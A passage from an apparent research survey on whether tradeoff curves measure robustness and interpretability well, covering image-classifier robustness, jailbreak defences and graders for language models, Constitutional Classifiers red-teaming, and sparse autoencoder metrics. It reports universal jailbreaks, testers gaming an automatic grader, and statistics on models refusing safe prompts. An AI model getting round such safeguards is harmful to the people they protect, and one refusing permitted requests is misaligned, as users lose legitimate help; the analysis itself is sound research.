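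The three positions conflict less than they appear to. Tsipras and colleagues show that a tradeoff can be unavoidable for some data, and Yang and colleagues show that it isn't unavoidable for the images in common datasets. The remaining disagreement is about what a classifier should do with an altered image. The standard definition is right when a vandal puts stickers on a stop sign, because it is still a stop sign, but it requires the wrong answer when the change turns a 3 into an 8. Which definition suits a given job depends on whether the changes in its threat model preserve the correct answer, and showing people a sample of the altered images is a way to check.

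### Ordinary photographs and new tasks

Many classifiers will never be attacked deliberately but will be used on images that differ from their training data, such as video frames or photographs of new scenes or from new cameras. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori and colleagues tested whether robustness to artificial changes helps with such images. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Models with higher ordinary accuracy also tend to do better on new photographs, so the researchers checked whether each model did better than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, brought little or no such benefit. Training on larger and more varied datasets helped most, but inconsistently. The robustness axis was therefore close to irrelevant to how well a classifier performed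 under ordinary variation in these tests. Giving up accuracy for robustness would have been a mistake for someone who wanted good performance on such images.

The curve was a better guide to transfer, where developers take a network trained on ImageNet and adapt it to another task. Salman and colleagues compared robust and ordinary networks on 12 such tasks in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet but often more accurate after adaptation, so choosing by ImageNet accuracy alone would often have picked the worse network. Among networks trained to the same level of robustness, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better, as a comparison by dominance assumes. However, the best ε varied by task, and developers cannot read it off the curve.

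## Do attack-resistance curves for language models predict how defences perform in use?

For language models, the curve plots attack success, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, against a measure of the model's helpfulness. Developers trace it by changing how hard they train the model to refuse or, if a separate classifier screens the model's answers, by changing the score at which the classifier blocks an answer. Both axes are harder to measure than accuracy on labelled photographs, because someone has to judge whether each answer is harmful, and helpfulness covers everything people might ask for.

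### Knowledge tests and refusals

MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, is a common measure of helpfulness. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare two kinds of adversarial training. An earlier method, R2D2, trains a model against altered text. The paper's own method alters the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which takes at most about a 300th of the computation. The table compares models trained with each method to Zephyr, an ordinary chat model of the same size.

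| | Zephyr | R2D2 | Continuous training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 60.3% | 61.7% | 56.7% |
| Conversation benchmark (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.28 | 5.74 | 5.51 |
| Success of one standard attack | 75% | 0% | 5% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 42.5% | 99% |

On a graph of MMLU score against resistance to this attack, R2D2 beats continuous training on both axes, but it refuses more than half of a set of harmless requests that includes "Tell me a story". It also did much worse than continuous training against two other attacks.

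MMLU scores didn't reflect the refusals partly because testers ran MMLU without a chat template, the fixed formatting that marks which text comes from the user. Chat models receive requests inside this template in use, and testers had included it in the safety tests. R2D2 refused far more readily with the template than without it, so the graph showed the model's safety with the template but its helpfulness without it.

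Adding the template to MMLU would not have been enough. When Xhonneux and colleagues added it, R2D2 refused only 308 of 5,700 questions, or 5%. The harmless requests had the same grammatical style as the harmful examples in R2D2's training data, and R2D2 had learned to refuse that style. MT-Bench does use the template, and R2D2 still scored slightly higher on it.

MMLU scores also don't reflect a difference in refusals between two versions of the researchers' own method. On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the versions scored 67.3% and 67.2% on MMLU, but one answered 65% of the harmless requests and the other 90%. There are only 40 harmless requests, and the researchers wrote them to expose unnecessary refusals, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users would be refused.

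### Tests of over-refusal

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?", and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. They labelled every response themselves. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Without the system prompt, these figures fell to 14% and 16%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts and partly refused 2%, and refused all but one of the unsafe prompts.

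The overall refusal rate depends on which prompts the test includes. GPT-4 fully refused 16 prompts in XSTest, and 13 of them were about private details of fictional characters, one of the test's ten prompt types. Without that type, its full refusal rate would have been 1.3%.

Newer models soon answered nearly all of XSTest correctly, so it could no longer distinguish between them. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a larger test, *OR-Bench*, by having one language model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones and keeping those that at least two of three other models judged safe. The test has 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the hard safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Cui and colleagues also found that many add-on defences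 stopped attacks but greatly increased over-refusal.

Refusal rates on the hard subset are weak evidence of how often models refuse in ordinary use, because the researchers chose its prompts from those that models had refused. Some of those refusals may be correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts the panel passed as safe could be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that would be up to about 1,450 prompts, more than the hard subset contains. Selecting prompts that models refuse would concentrate these harmful prompts in the subset unless later checks removed them.

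### Who decides that an attack succeeded?

Many studies of attacks have counted any answer that isn't an explicit refusal as a success for the attacker. But an answer can be willing and useless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed a grader that gives each answer the score

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. An empty answer scores 0, the same as a refusal.

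They then compared automatic graders with the median verdict of five people on 1,361 responses. The table shows how much each grader overrated the responses on a scale from 0 to 1, and how well its ranking of 17 attack methods against GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with the human ranking.

| Grader | Average overrating | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.484 | −0.39 |
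| GPT-4 with a grading prompt | 0.208 | 0.16 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted model | 0.012 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned model | −0.023 | 0.90 |

The most lenient grader ranked the methods in an order closer to the reverse of the human ranking than to the human ranking itself. Souly and colleagues explain this by showing that attacks better at overcoming refusals also tended to make the model's answers worse. They found the same decline in a model with no safety training and on harmless MMLU questions, where a change in willingness to answer couldn't be the cause.

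Souly and colleagues ranked attacks, but a grader can reverse a ranking of defences too. Suppose it flags a share t of the truly harmful answers and a share f of the rest. If the true attack success rate is s, the measured rate is

f + (t − f)s.

Let t be the fraction of successful attacks that are counted as successes, and f the fraction of failed attacks that are wrongly counted as successes. If t and f are the same for both defences and t is larger than f, the better defence still has the lower measured attack success rate, though by a smaller margin. If f differs between the defences, the better one may have the higher measured rate. In an invented example, attacks truly succeed 10% of the time against defence A and 5% against defence B, and t is 0.9 for both. If f is 0.05 for A and 0.30 for B, the measured rates are 13.5% for A and 33% for B.

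A defence that makes a model produce strange text could cause such a difference. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises this concern about Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains models to give meaningless output when they meet unsafe content, but didn't test it. It tested how well leading language-model graders agree with people on the kinds of answers that robustness tests produce, and found that on average the graders did no better than chance. If t and f are about equal, the measured rate hardly depends on s, and the paper concludes that some reported improvements in attacks were grading errors. This result is much worse than the correlations of 0.82 to 0.90 above, but those concern averages over many answers, which can rank methods correctly even when many individual verdicts are wrong, and they come from older attacks and models.

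### Safety scores that follow capability

Comparing defences on different models adds another difficulty, because the models may differ in general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks track general ability. It reduced the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests to one number per model, using the direction along which the models varied most, which captured 71% of the variation. It then calculated the rank correlation between this number and the models' scores on each safety benchmark.

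| Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Everyday moral judgement (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Three tests of resistance to attacks that seek harmful answers | −0.28 to −0.43 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks Ren and colleagues examined correlated strongly with capability. A developer could raise those scores by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The correlation makes the scores weak evidence for a safety method, though such a benchmark isn't worthless, since more capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions.

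Attack resistance had a weak negative correlation with capability, so capability confounds these curves mainly through the helpfulness axis, where people plot MT-Bench or MMLU scores. MMLU is itself one of the 12 capability tests. If one team applies its defence to a strong model and another applies a different defence to a weak one, the first team's curve will show more helpfulness, and may show slightly less attack resistance, even if the two defences are equally good.

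Holding the underlying model constant removes this confounding. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, an average squared error of predicted probabilities. It can fairly compare methods for improving one model's calibration, which is the match between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Across chat models, though, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a purer measure of calibration error. Ren and colleagues also note that researchers have often ignored the norm of holding the model constant. The R2D2 comparison doesn't fully meet this norm, because R2D2 started from the base model Mistral 7B, while continuous training started from Zephyr. Some of the five-point gap on MMLU may therefore come from the starting models rather than the defences.

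### Constitutional Classifiers under human attack

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a defence under conditions closer to use. Anthropic's system adds two classifiers to a language model. One reads the user's input, and the other reads the answer as it appears and can stop it partway. Developers write a constitution, which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and language models use it to generate training examples for the classifiers. The system was meant to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

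About 183 people tried to defeat a prototype defence, for rewards of up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None submitted a strategy that got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. However, the prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

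An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations and increased the compute needed by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks seeking chemical-weapons information from 86% to below 5%. But Sharma and colleagues didn't put this version through the human test. The thousands of hours of human testing and the 0.38-point increase therefore come from different versions and can't be combined into one point on a tradeoff curve.

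Even the success rate against a model without classifiers depended heavily on the test. It was 86% for the automatic attacks but about 14% for a sample of the human testers' prompts. Adding both of the prototype's classifiers cut the 14% to 0.5%. The researchers had kept only automatic attacks that worked on a model without safety training, which raised the 86% figure. The human testers had written their prompts for the guarded system, so the prompts were probably often poor attacks on an unguarded one. The tests also used somewhat different models, questions and grading thresholds.

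Human testing also has grading problems. In the most successful reports, testers had mostly exploited the automatic grader instead of defeating the classifiers. The answers they obtained scored well but, in the researchers' judgement, were much less useful than an unguarded model's. Anthropic paid testers according to the grader's scores, so this is a case of adversarial Goodhart. It made the defence look worse than it was.

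### From test results to real traffic

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported results from human attacks, compute use and refusals on real traffic for four successive systems. The first has separate input and output classifiers, as in 2025. The second uses an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the question. The third screens all traffic with a classifier that needs little compute and passes about 10% to a stronger one. In the fourth, a linear probe on the guarded model's activations screens the traffic, and the probe and a classifier together decide on suspicious exchanges.

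| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final, with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

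The result for the oldest system contradicts what the automatic tests had suggested. In 2025, no single technique in the automatic set got the system to answer all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks. Human testers found four strategies that got a system of the same design to answer every question, after 27 hours of work on average. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Defences with near-zero failure rates on fixed tests have also failed against attackers who adapt to them, so measured resistance is only an upper bound on actual resistance, as it is for image classifiers.

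The human results don't support a fine ranking either, because the counts are so small. The oldest system had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the final system would be expected to have 3.7 in its 198,000 attempts. If vulnerabilities turned up at random, it would have one or none about 12% of the time, so its single vulnerability could be luck. The evidence that the newer designs are better as a group is stronger, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. But the systems guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed partway through.

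Cunningham and colleagues also show how a proxy for refusals can mislead. They set the thresholds of the two oldest systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The two systems would have the same value on a graph axis showing WildChat refusals, but the older one refused almost twice as often on Anthropic's real traffic. Systems with the same overall refusal rate can also differ in which requests they refuse. With thresholds matched on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. Sharma and colleagues had similarly found that their classifiers increased refusals more for harmless chemistry questions than for traffic as a whole.

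The fixed tests were still useful for choosing a design. Cunningham and colleagues ran candidate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work was not in the training data. The combination of probe and classifier let through the fewest attacks, partly because their errors were less alike than those of two ordinary classifiers. The researchers had chosen the combination's weights on the same test data, which slightly inflates its result. Human testers then found fewer vulnerabilities per attempt in the system built on this design than in any other, so the two kinds of test appear to agree, though the counts are too small to be sure.

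The savings in compute were harder to predict. On the fixed test, the combination could beat the stronger classifier with a hundredth of the compute. On real traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. Since that classifier uses nearly all the compute, this implies about an 18-fold saving, although the developers may have chosen a more cautious setting.

The final system needs the least compute and has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but it refuses about 500 queries per million, compared with 360 for the two-stage system. So choosing between them depends on how much a refusal matters. Some of the 500 may be genuine attacks, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be lower. Cunningham and colleagues measured the final system's refusal rate in a shadow deployment, running it alongside the live service for a month from December 2025 to January 2026. This kind of trial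 can't measure how many attacks succeed, because the classifiers don't flag the attacks they miss.

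## What can a sparsity-against-fidelity curve reward besides useful features?

For a sparse autoencoder (SAE), L0 is a count and fidelity is an average error, so both can be computed from a model's activations with very little noise. This makes the curve more reliable than measurements of attack success, which depend on judging a model's answers. Its weakness is validity, because an SAE can lower its L0 or its error in ways that make its latents harder to use.

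### The training penalty and the metrics

Training a basic SAE minimises the squared error between the activations x and their reconstruction x̂, plus an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the latent values. Developers use this penalty because they want a low L0, but L0 counts the nonzero latents, so it changes in jumps and gradient descent can't minimise it directly. Training could shrink the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by making every latent value smaller and every latent's direction longer. To prevent this, developers commonly fix the length of each direction at 1.

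Fidelity has two common measures. Unexplained variance compares the SAE's error with the error of always guessing the average activation x̄:

average ‖x − x̂‖² / average ‖x − x̄‖².

A perfect reconstruction scores 0 and the constant guess scores 1. This measure gives equal weight to errors in every direction, whether or not the language model makes use of that direction. The other measure, loss recovered, is based on running the language model with the reconstruction in place of the original activations. Let H_orig be the model's ordinary loss at predicting text, in nats per token, H_SAE its loss with the reconstruction, and H_zero its loss with the activations set to zero. Then

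loss recovered = (H_zero − H_SAE) / (H_zero − H_orig).

Suppose the loss is 2.5 nats for the original model, 12.5 with the activations zeroed and 2.7 with the SAE's reconstruction. The SAE recovers 9.8 of the 10 nats that zeroing adds, or 98%, even though the remaining 0.2 nats mean that the model typically gives the correct next token about 18% less probability than before.

These numbers are realistic. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) reports that Gemma 7B has a loss of 2.54 normally and 12.45 with one layer zeroed. The fraction of loss recovered is high because zeroing a whole layer damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million latents,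 trained on GPT-4, that recovered 98.2% of the loss. But with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

The same rise of 0.2 nats also gives different scores in different parts of Gemma 7B. The score is 98% at the layer just mentioned (layer 27) and 99.3% at layer 13, where zeroing raises the loss more. It is −37% at one of the model's smaller components, where zeroing raises the loss by only 0.15 nats. Scores from different parts of a model are therefore not comparable. But within one part, loss recovered is a rescaling of the rise in loss, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, so ranking SAEs by either measure gives the same order.

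### How the curve came to justify new designs

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons had proved hard to interpret. One neuron described in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with others. In 2023, researchers began using SAEs to separate these directions in small language models, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic applied them to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

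Researchers had no list of a model's true concepts to check an SAE's dictionary against, so they judged SAEs by L0 and fidelity. By 2024, the sparsity-against-fidelity curve was the main argument for new designs.

| Design | When a latent is active | Reported result on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Its value is above zero | The baseline |
| Gated | A separate gate for it opens | Often the same fidelity as ReLU at half the L0 |
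| TopK | It is among the K largest for this token | Better than ReLU, about level with Gated |
| BatchTopK | It is among the B × K largest in a batch of B tokens | Best of seven designs at L0 below 100 |
| JumpReLU | It exceeds a threshold learned for that latent | Slightly better than Gated and TopK |

The results for Gated and TopK come from the papers that introduced them, and the BatchTopK result from Karvonen and colleagues. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* cites the last result from earlier work as a reason for choosing JumpReLU. In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison, JumpReLU did slightly worse than TopK at low L0, so small leads may depend on who trains the SAEs.

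The L1 penalty makes active latents too small, and the Gated design corrects this. Suppose only one latent is active, and its correct value is a. Training minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the latent's value is 0.9, so the reconstruction is too small. A Gated SAE computes whether a latent is active in one step and how large it is in another, and applies the penalty only to the first. TopK and BatchTopK drop the penalty and limit the number of active latents, while JumpReLU penalises L0 directly, using an approximate gradient.

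All these changes bring training closer to optimising the curve, which helps only as far as the curve measures the right thing. Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked people to rate 342 latents without telling them which design each came from, and could not show that the Gated ones were easier to interpret.

Even the two measures of fidelity can disagree between designs. Gao and colleagues found a smooth relation between reconstruction error and damage to the language model's predictions for TopK SAEs of different widths at a fixed L0. But at the same reconstruction error, TopK SAEs did less damage than other designs. The invented example in the first section showed the same pattern, with a proxy that tracked the result within each method but misled comparisons between methods.

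### One latent at a time

The infinitely wide SAE from the first section, which Gao and colleagues also describe in a footnote, has a latent for every direction an activation can take, so it needs only one active latent. Each latent stands for a whole activation rather than a part of it, so two sentences about Paris could activate two latents with nothing in common.

Real SAEs are nowhere near this limit. If activations were spread evenly over 100 dimensions, an SAE with one active latent would need a dictionary of roughly 10⁵⁰ entries to leave 10% of the variance unexplained. But small steps toward the limit also improve the curve. Suppose a text describes objects that each have one of 10 colours and one of 10 shapes. A dictionary of 20 latents, one for each colour and each shape, can represent every object exactly with two active latents. A dictionary of 100 combinations, such as "red triangle",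 needs only one, so it has half the L0 at equal fidelity, even though it has no latent for "red".

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) calls this feature composition. It also describes feature splitting, in which separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace a single punctuation latent. Both effects use extra latents, so a wider SAE has more opportunity to improve its curve in this way. Width can't explain why the Gated SAEs had a better curve than the ordinary ones, though, because Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents to equalise training compute.

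### Feature absorption

An SAE can also lower its L0 without any spare latents when one feature always accompanies another, as Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *A is for Absorption*. In their example, the feature "starts with S" is present whenever the word is "short".

Suppose a general feature occurs alone on 10% of tokens and together with a special case on another 5%. Let the directions of the two features be perpendicular unit vectors, g and s. A faithful dictionary has latents with directions g and s. An absorbed dictionary has latents with directions g and g + s, and the first is inactive whenever the special case occurs. Both dictionaries reconstruct every token exactly.

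| Token contains | Share of tokens | Active latents, faithful | Active latents, absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General feature alone | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| General feature and special case | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The absorbed dictionary has a 25% lower L0 at equal fidelity, so it scores better on the curve. But the general feature occurs on 15% of tokens and its latent is active on only 10%, so the latent misses a third of the feature's occurrences. People usually interpret a latent by looking at tokens on which it is active. Here all of those tokens start with S, so people would wrongly conclude that the latent detects every word that starts with S.

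Chanin and colleagues prove that training can reach this solution gradually. They let the special latent take over a fraction δ of the general direction, so that its direction is s + δg, while the general latent's value on special cases falls to 1 − δ. The reconstruction stays exact for every δ, and the average L1 penalty is

0.10 + 0.05(2 − δ),

which falls steadily from 0.20 to 0.15 as δ goes from 0 to 1. L0 stays at 0.20 until δ reaches 1 and only then drops to 0.15, so the L1 penalty provides a slope that L0 alone would not. The proof lets the direction s + δg grow longer than 1. If every direction must have length 1, the penalty still falls, but only to about 0.17. Designs without an L1 penalty don't escape the problem, since Chanin and colleagues also observed absorption in TopK SAEs.

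"A is for Absorption" describes a real case in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B. One latent responds to tokens that start with S but stays inactive on "short", where a latent for variants of that word is active instead. This second latent is only about a fifth as well aligned with the direction that a linear probe uses to detect an initial S, but it activates about five times as strongly on this token, so it contributes about as much of that direction as the main latent does elsewhere. Switching it off affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. When its component along the probe's direction was removed first, switching off the rest had no significant effect.

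They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with more in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure counts only clear cases, in which the main latent is completely inactive and a single other latent takes over, so it probably underestimates absorption.

The harm from absorption depends on how people use the SAE. The SAE still contains the information, and someone who knew that the "short" latent also stands for an initial S could combine the two latents and catch every case. But nobody knows in advance which latents have absorbed what. If a safety team monitored a single latent for deception, it would miss the kinds that other latents had absorbed, without any warning.

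### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, to remove the incentive for absorption. The latents have a fixed order, and the SAE must reconstruct the activations several times, using a longer part of the list each time. Training minimises the sum of the errors,

Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖²,

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. In the main experiment, m took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

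Suppose that in the example above, the shortest list contains only the general latent. On tokens with both features, the activation is g + s. In the faithful dictionary, the general latent is active on these tokens, so the short list reconstructs g and leaves a squared error of 1. In the absorbed dictionary, the special latent has absorbed the general feature, so the short list reconstructs nothing and leaves a squared error of 2. Averaged over all tokens, the short list's error is 0.05 for the faithful dictionary and 0.10 for the absorbed one, while the full list's error is zero for both. The nested loss therefore favours the faithful dictionary.

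A Matryoshka SAE loses some fidelity because it uses active latents on general features that more specific latents could have covered, which leaves fewer for everything else. At an L0 of 40 on Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance with an absorption rate of 0.05, while a BatchTopK SAE explained 72% with an absorption rate of 0.49. Anyone who chose by variance explained would therefore have picked the SAE with about ten times as much absorption. At higher L0, the two designs damaged the language model's predictions about equally, so how much fidelity the Matryoshka SAE appears to lose depends on the metric. It also took about 50% longer to train.

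*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that this design doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity. The short lists can also distort the general latents. In the example, when a single latent has to cover both g and g + s, pointing it 22.5° away from g towards s minimizes the short list's error, cutting it from 0.05 to 0.03. The full list's error favours a direction closer to g, but the short list's error still favours mixing some of the special case into the general latent.

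### The wrong L0

Training similarly pushes ordinary SAEs to mix features if their L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that the correct L0 is the number of features the language model has active on an average token, whereas a tradeoff curve always treats a lower L0 as better.

Suppose two features, at right angles and with length 1, each occur alone on 10% of tokens and together on another 10%. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per token. With the correct directions, it misses one feature whenever both occur, so its average squared error is 0.10. If each latent is turned 22.5° towards the other feature, neither matches its own feature exactly, but each fits better when both occur, and the average squared error falls to 0.059. The wrong dictionary therefore has lower error at the same sparsity, so both training and the curve favor it. If the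 SAE could use two latents per token, the correct dictionary would have no error.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrated the effect with artificial activations built from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, the trained SAE mixed features together and had an error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. A researcher choosing between training methods by this curve would have rejected one that found the true features. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also made some latents mix features but left many correct, whereas setting it too low affected every latent.

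In a simpler setting where two features were active on average, even a slightly low L0 of 1.8 produced mixing, although training had started from the correct dictionary. Each latent picked up a positive component of features that tended to occur with its own feature, and a negative component of features that tended not to. In a language model, the paper suggests, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

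Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for indirect evidence of it. Latents that mix the same features point in similar directions, so the average similarity between latents should be lowest near the correct L0. In the artificial data, it was lowest at an L0 of 11. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents were also best at classifying text at roughly that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

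If this estimate is right, the curve separates designs mainly where it is least reliable. Karvonen and colleagues found clear differences in fidelity between designs at L0 below 100, but most designs had about the same fidelity at L0 between 100 and 500.

The case is weaker for language models than for artificial data. For one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the similarity barely changed over a wide range of L0, so it could rule out very low values but not identify the best one. In the earlier experiments on absorption, the public SAEs for the same model had their cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 between 25 and 100. The best L0 may therefore differ between features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others.

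### Equal scores, different tasks

Two SAEs can also have the same L0 and error but suit different tasks, as *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* proved in July 2026. For example, suppose one SAE reconstructs the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another reconstructs them as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both use one latent per activation and have a total squared error of 0.25, so they occupy the same point on the curve.

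Each task here is to fit a linear probe, with a penalty on large weights, that predicts a label from the activations. Suppose the label is 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second. With a penalty of the size used in the paper's illustration, a probe fitted to the original activations predicts 0.50 for the first activation. A probe fitted to the first SAE's reconstructions predicts 0.69, while one fitted to the second SAE's predicts 0.50. If the labels are swapped, the second SAE distorts the prediction instead.

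The proof shows only that such pairs exist, but the paper's experiments found a similar pattern in trained SAEs. Adding a term to the training loss that protects linear probes reduced the average distortion of their predictions on GPT-2 small by about 11%, with almost no change in reconstruction error or L0. The new SAEs did clearly better on about two thirds of randomly chosen tasks, but every batch of test data included tasks on which the standard SAEs did better. Knowing the intended tasks in advance helps. In a simulation where training protected a stated family of tasks, the typical distortion on new tasks from that family fell by 25%, with no apparent worsening of reconstruction.

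### What poor fidelity can rule out

Fidelity still matters because an SAE describes only the part of the activations that it reconstructs. However clear its latents are, they can't explain what the language model does with the rest. In the GPT-4 SAE, much may be missing even at 98.2% loss recovered. If the model's predictions with the reconstruction resemble those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, the SAE may not describe some of the abilities gained from the other nine tenths. Those could well be the abilities that safety researchers most want to examine.

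This is a good reason to accept Karvonen and colleagues' description of the curve as "necessary but not sufficient". They give a narrower reason, which is that small gains on the curve needn't produce better representations or better results on interpretability tasks. BatchTopK SAEs' two-point lead over Matryoshka SAEs in variance explained is one such small gain, and would be a poor reason to reject the Matryoshka design.

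Larger gaps in fidelity deserve more weight, but only at a suitable L0. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, the true dictionary's error was 79% higher than the trained SAE's when L0 was less than half its correct value. A dictionary of the true features should have low error once L0 allows enough active latents to represent every feature present. Poor fidelity at a high L0 is therefore a much better reason to reject an SAE than poor fidelity at a low L0.

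## Have sparse autoencoders with better curves been more useful in practice?

Critics of SAEs argue that a better sparsity-against-fidelity curve doesn't reliably mean a better SAE, and that SAEs lose to simpler tools such as linear probes. These claims are independent. For example, the curve might rank SAEs perfectly even if a probe beat them all. Testing whether the curve is a good guide to choosing an SAE therefore requires comparing SAEs with one another.

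### SAEBench

The largest such comparison is SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs: ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and p-annealing, which changes the sparsity penalty. They trained them all on the same text in the same order. The SAEs had dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. Most of the results are for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers scored the SAEs on eight metrics.

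| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Fidelity, compared at each L0 |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can predict, from a written description of a latent, which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether a classifier can detect a concept, such as a profession, from one or a few latents |
| Absorption | How much other latents take over a latent's concept |
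| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact (the country Paris is in) without altering another (the language of its people) |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biological knowledge but spares other knowledge |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from using a misleading cue, such as gender when it should detect profession |
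| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class but not the others |

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK had the best curve, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Although Matryoshka SAEs came fifth, they scored best on five other metrics (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP) at the L0 values people typically use. They led by 30–40% on absorption and SCR.

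The curve correctly showed the largest gap between designs. ReLU SAEs came last on it, and every other design also beat them on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, although wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 were the best of all at detecting a concept from a single latent. The curve poorly predicted how the other designs compared with each other. For example, Gated SAEs had better fidelity than p-annealing SAEs but consistently did worse on absorption.

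Widening an SAE generally improved both its fidelity and its interpretability score, whatever its design. But it also increased absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, and lowered SCR scores for most designs. Adding latents can therefore improve an SAE's curve while making its latents separate concepts less cleanly. Some of this decline may be due to undertraining, because the widest SAEs were trained on no more text than the narrowest.

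The best L0 also depended on the task. Latents were often easier to interpret at a low L0, but RAVEL and TPP scores were highest at an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

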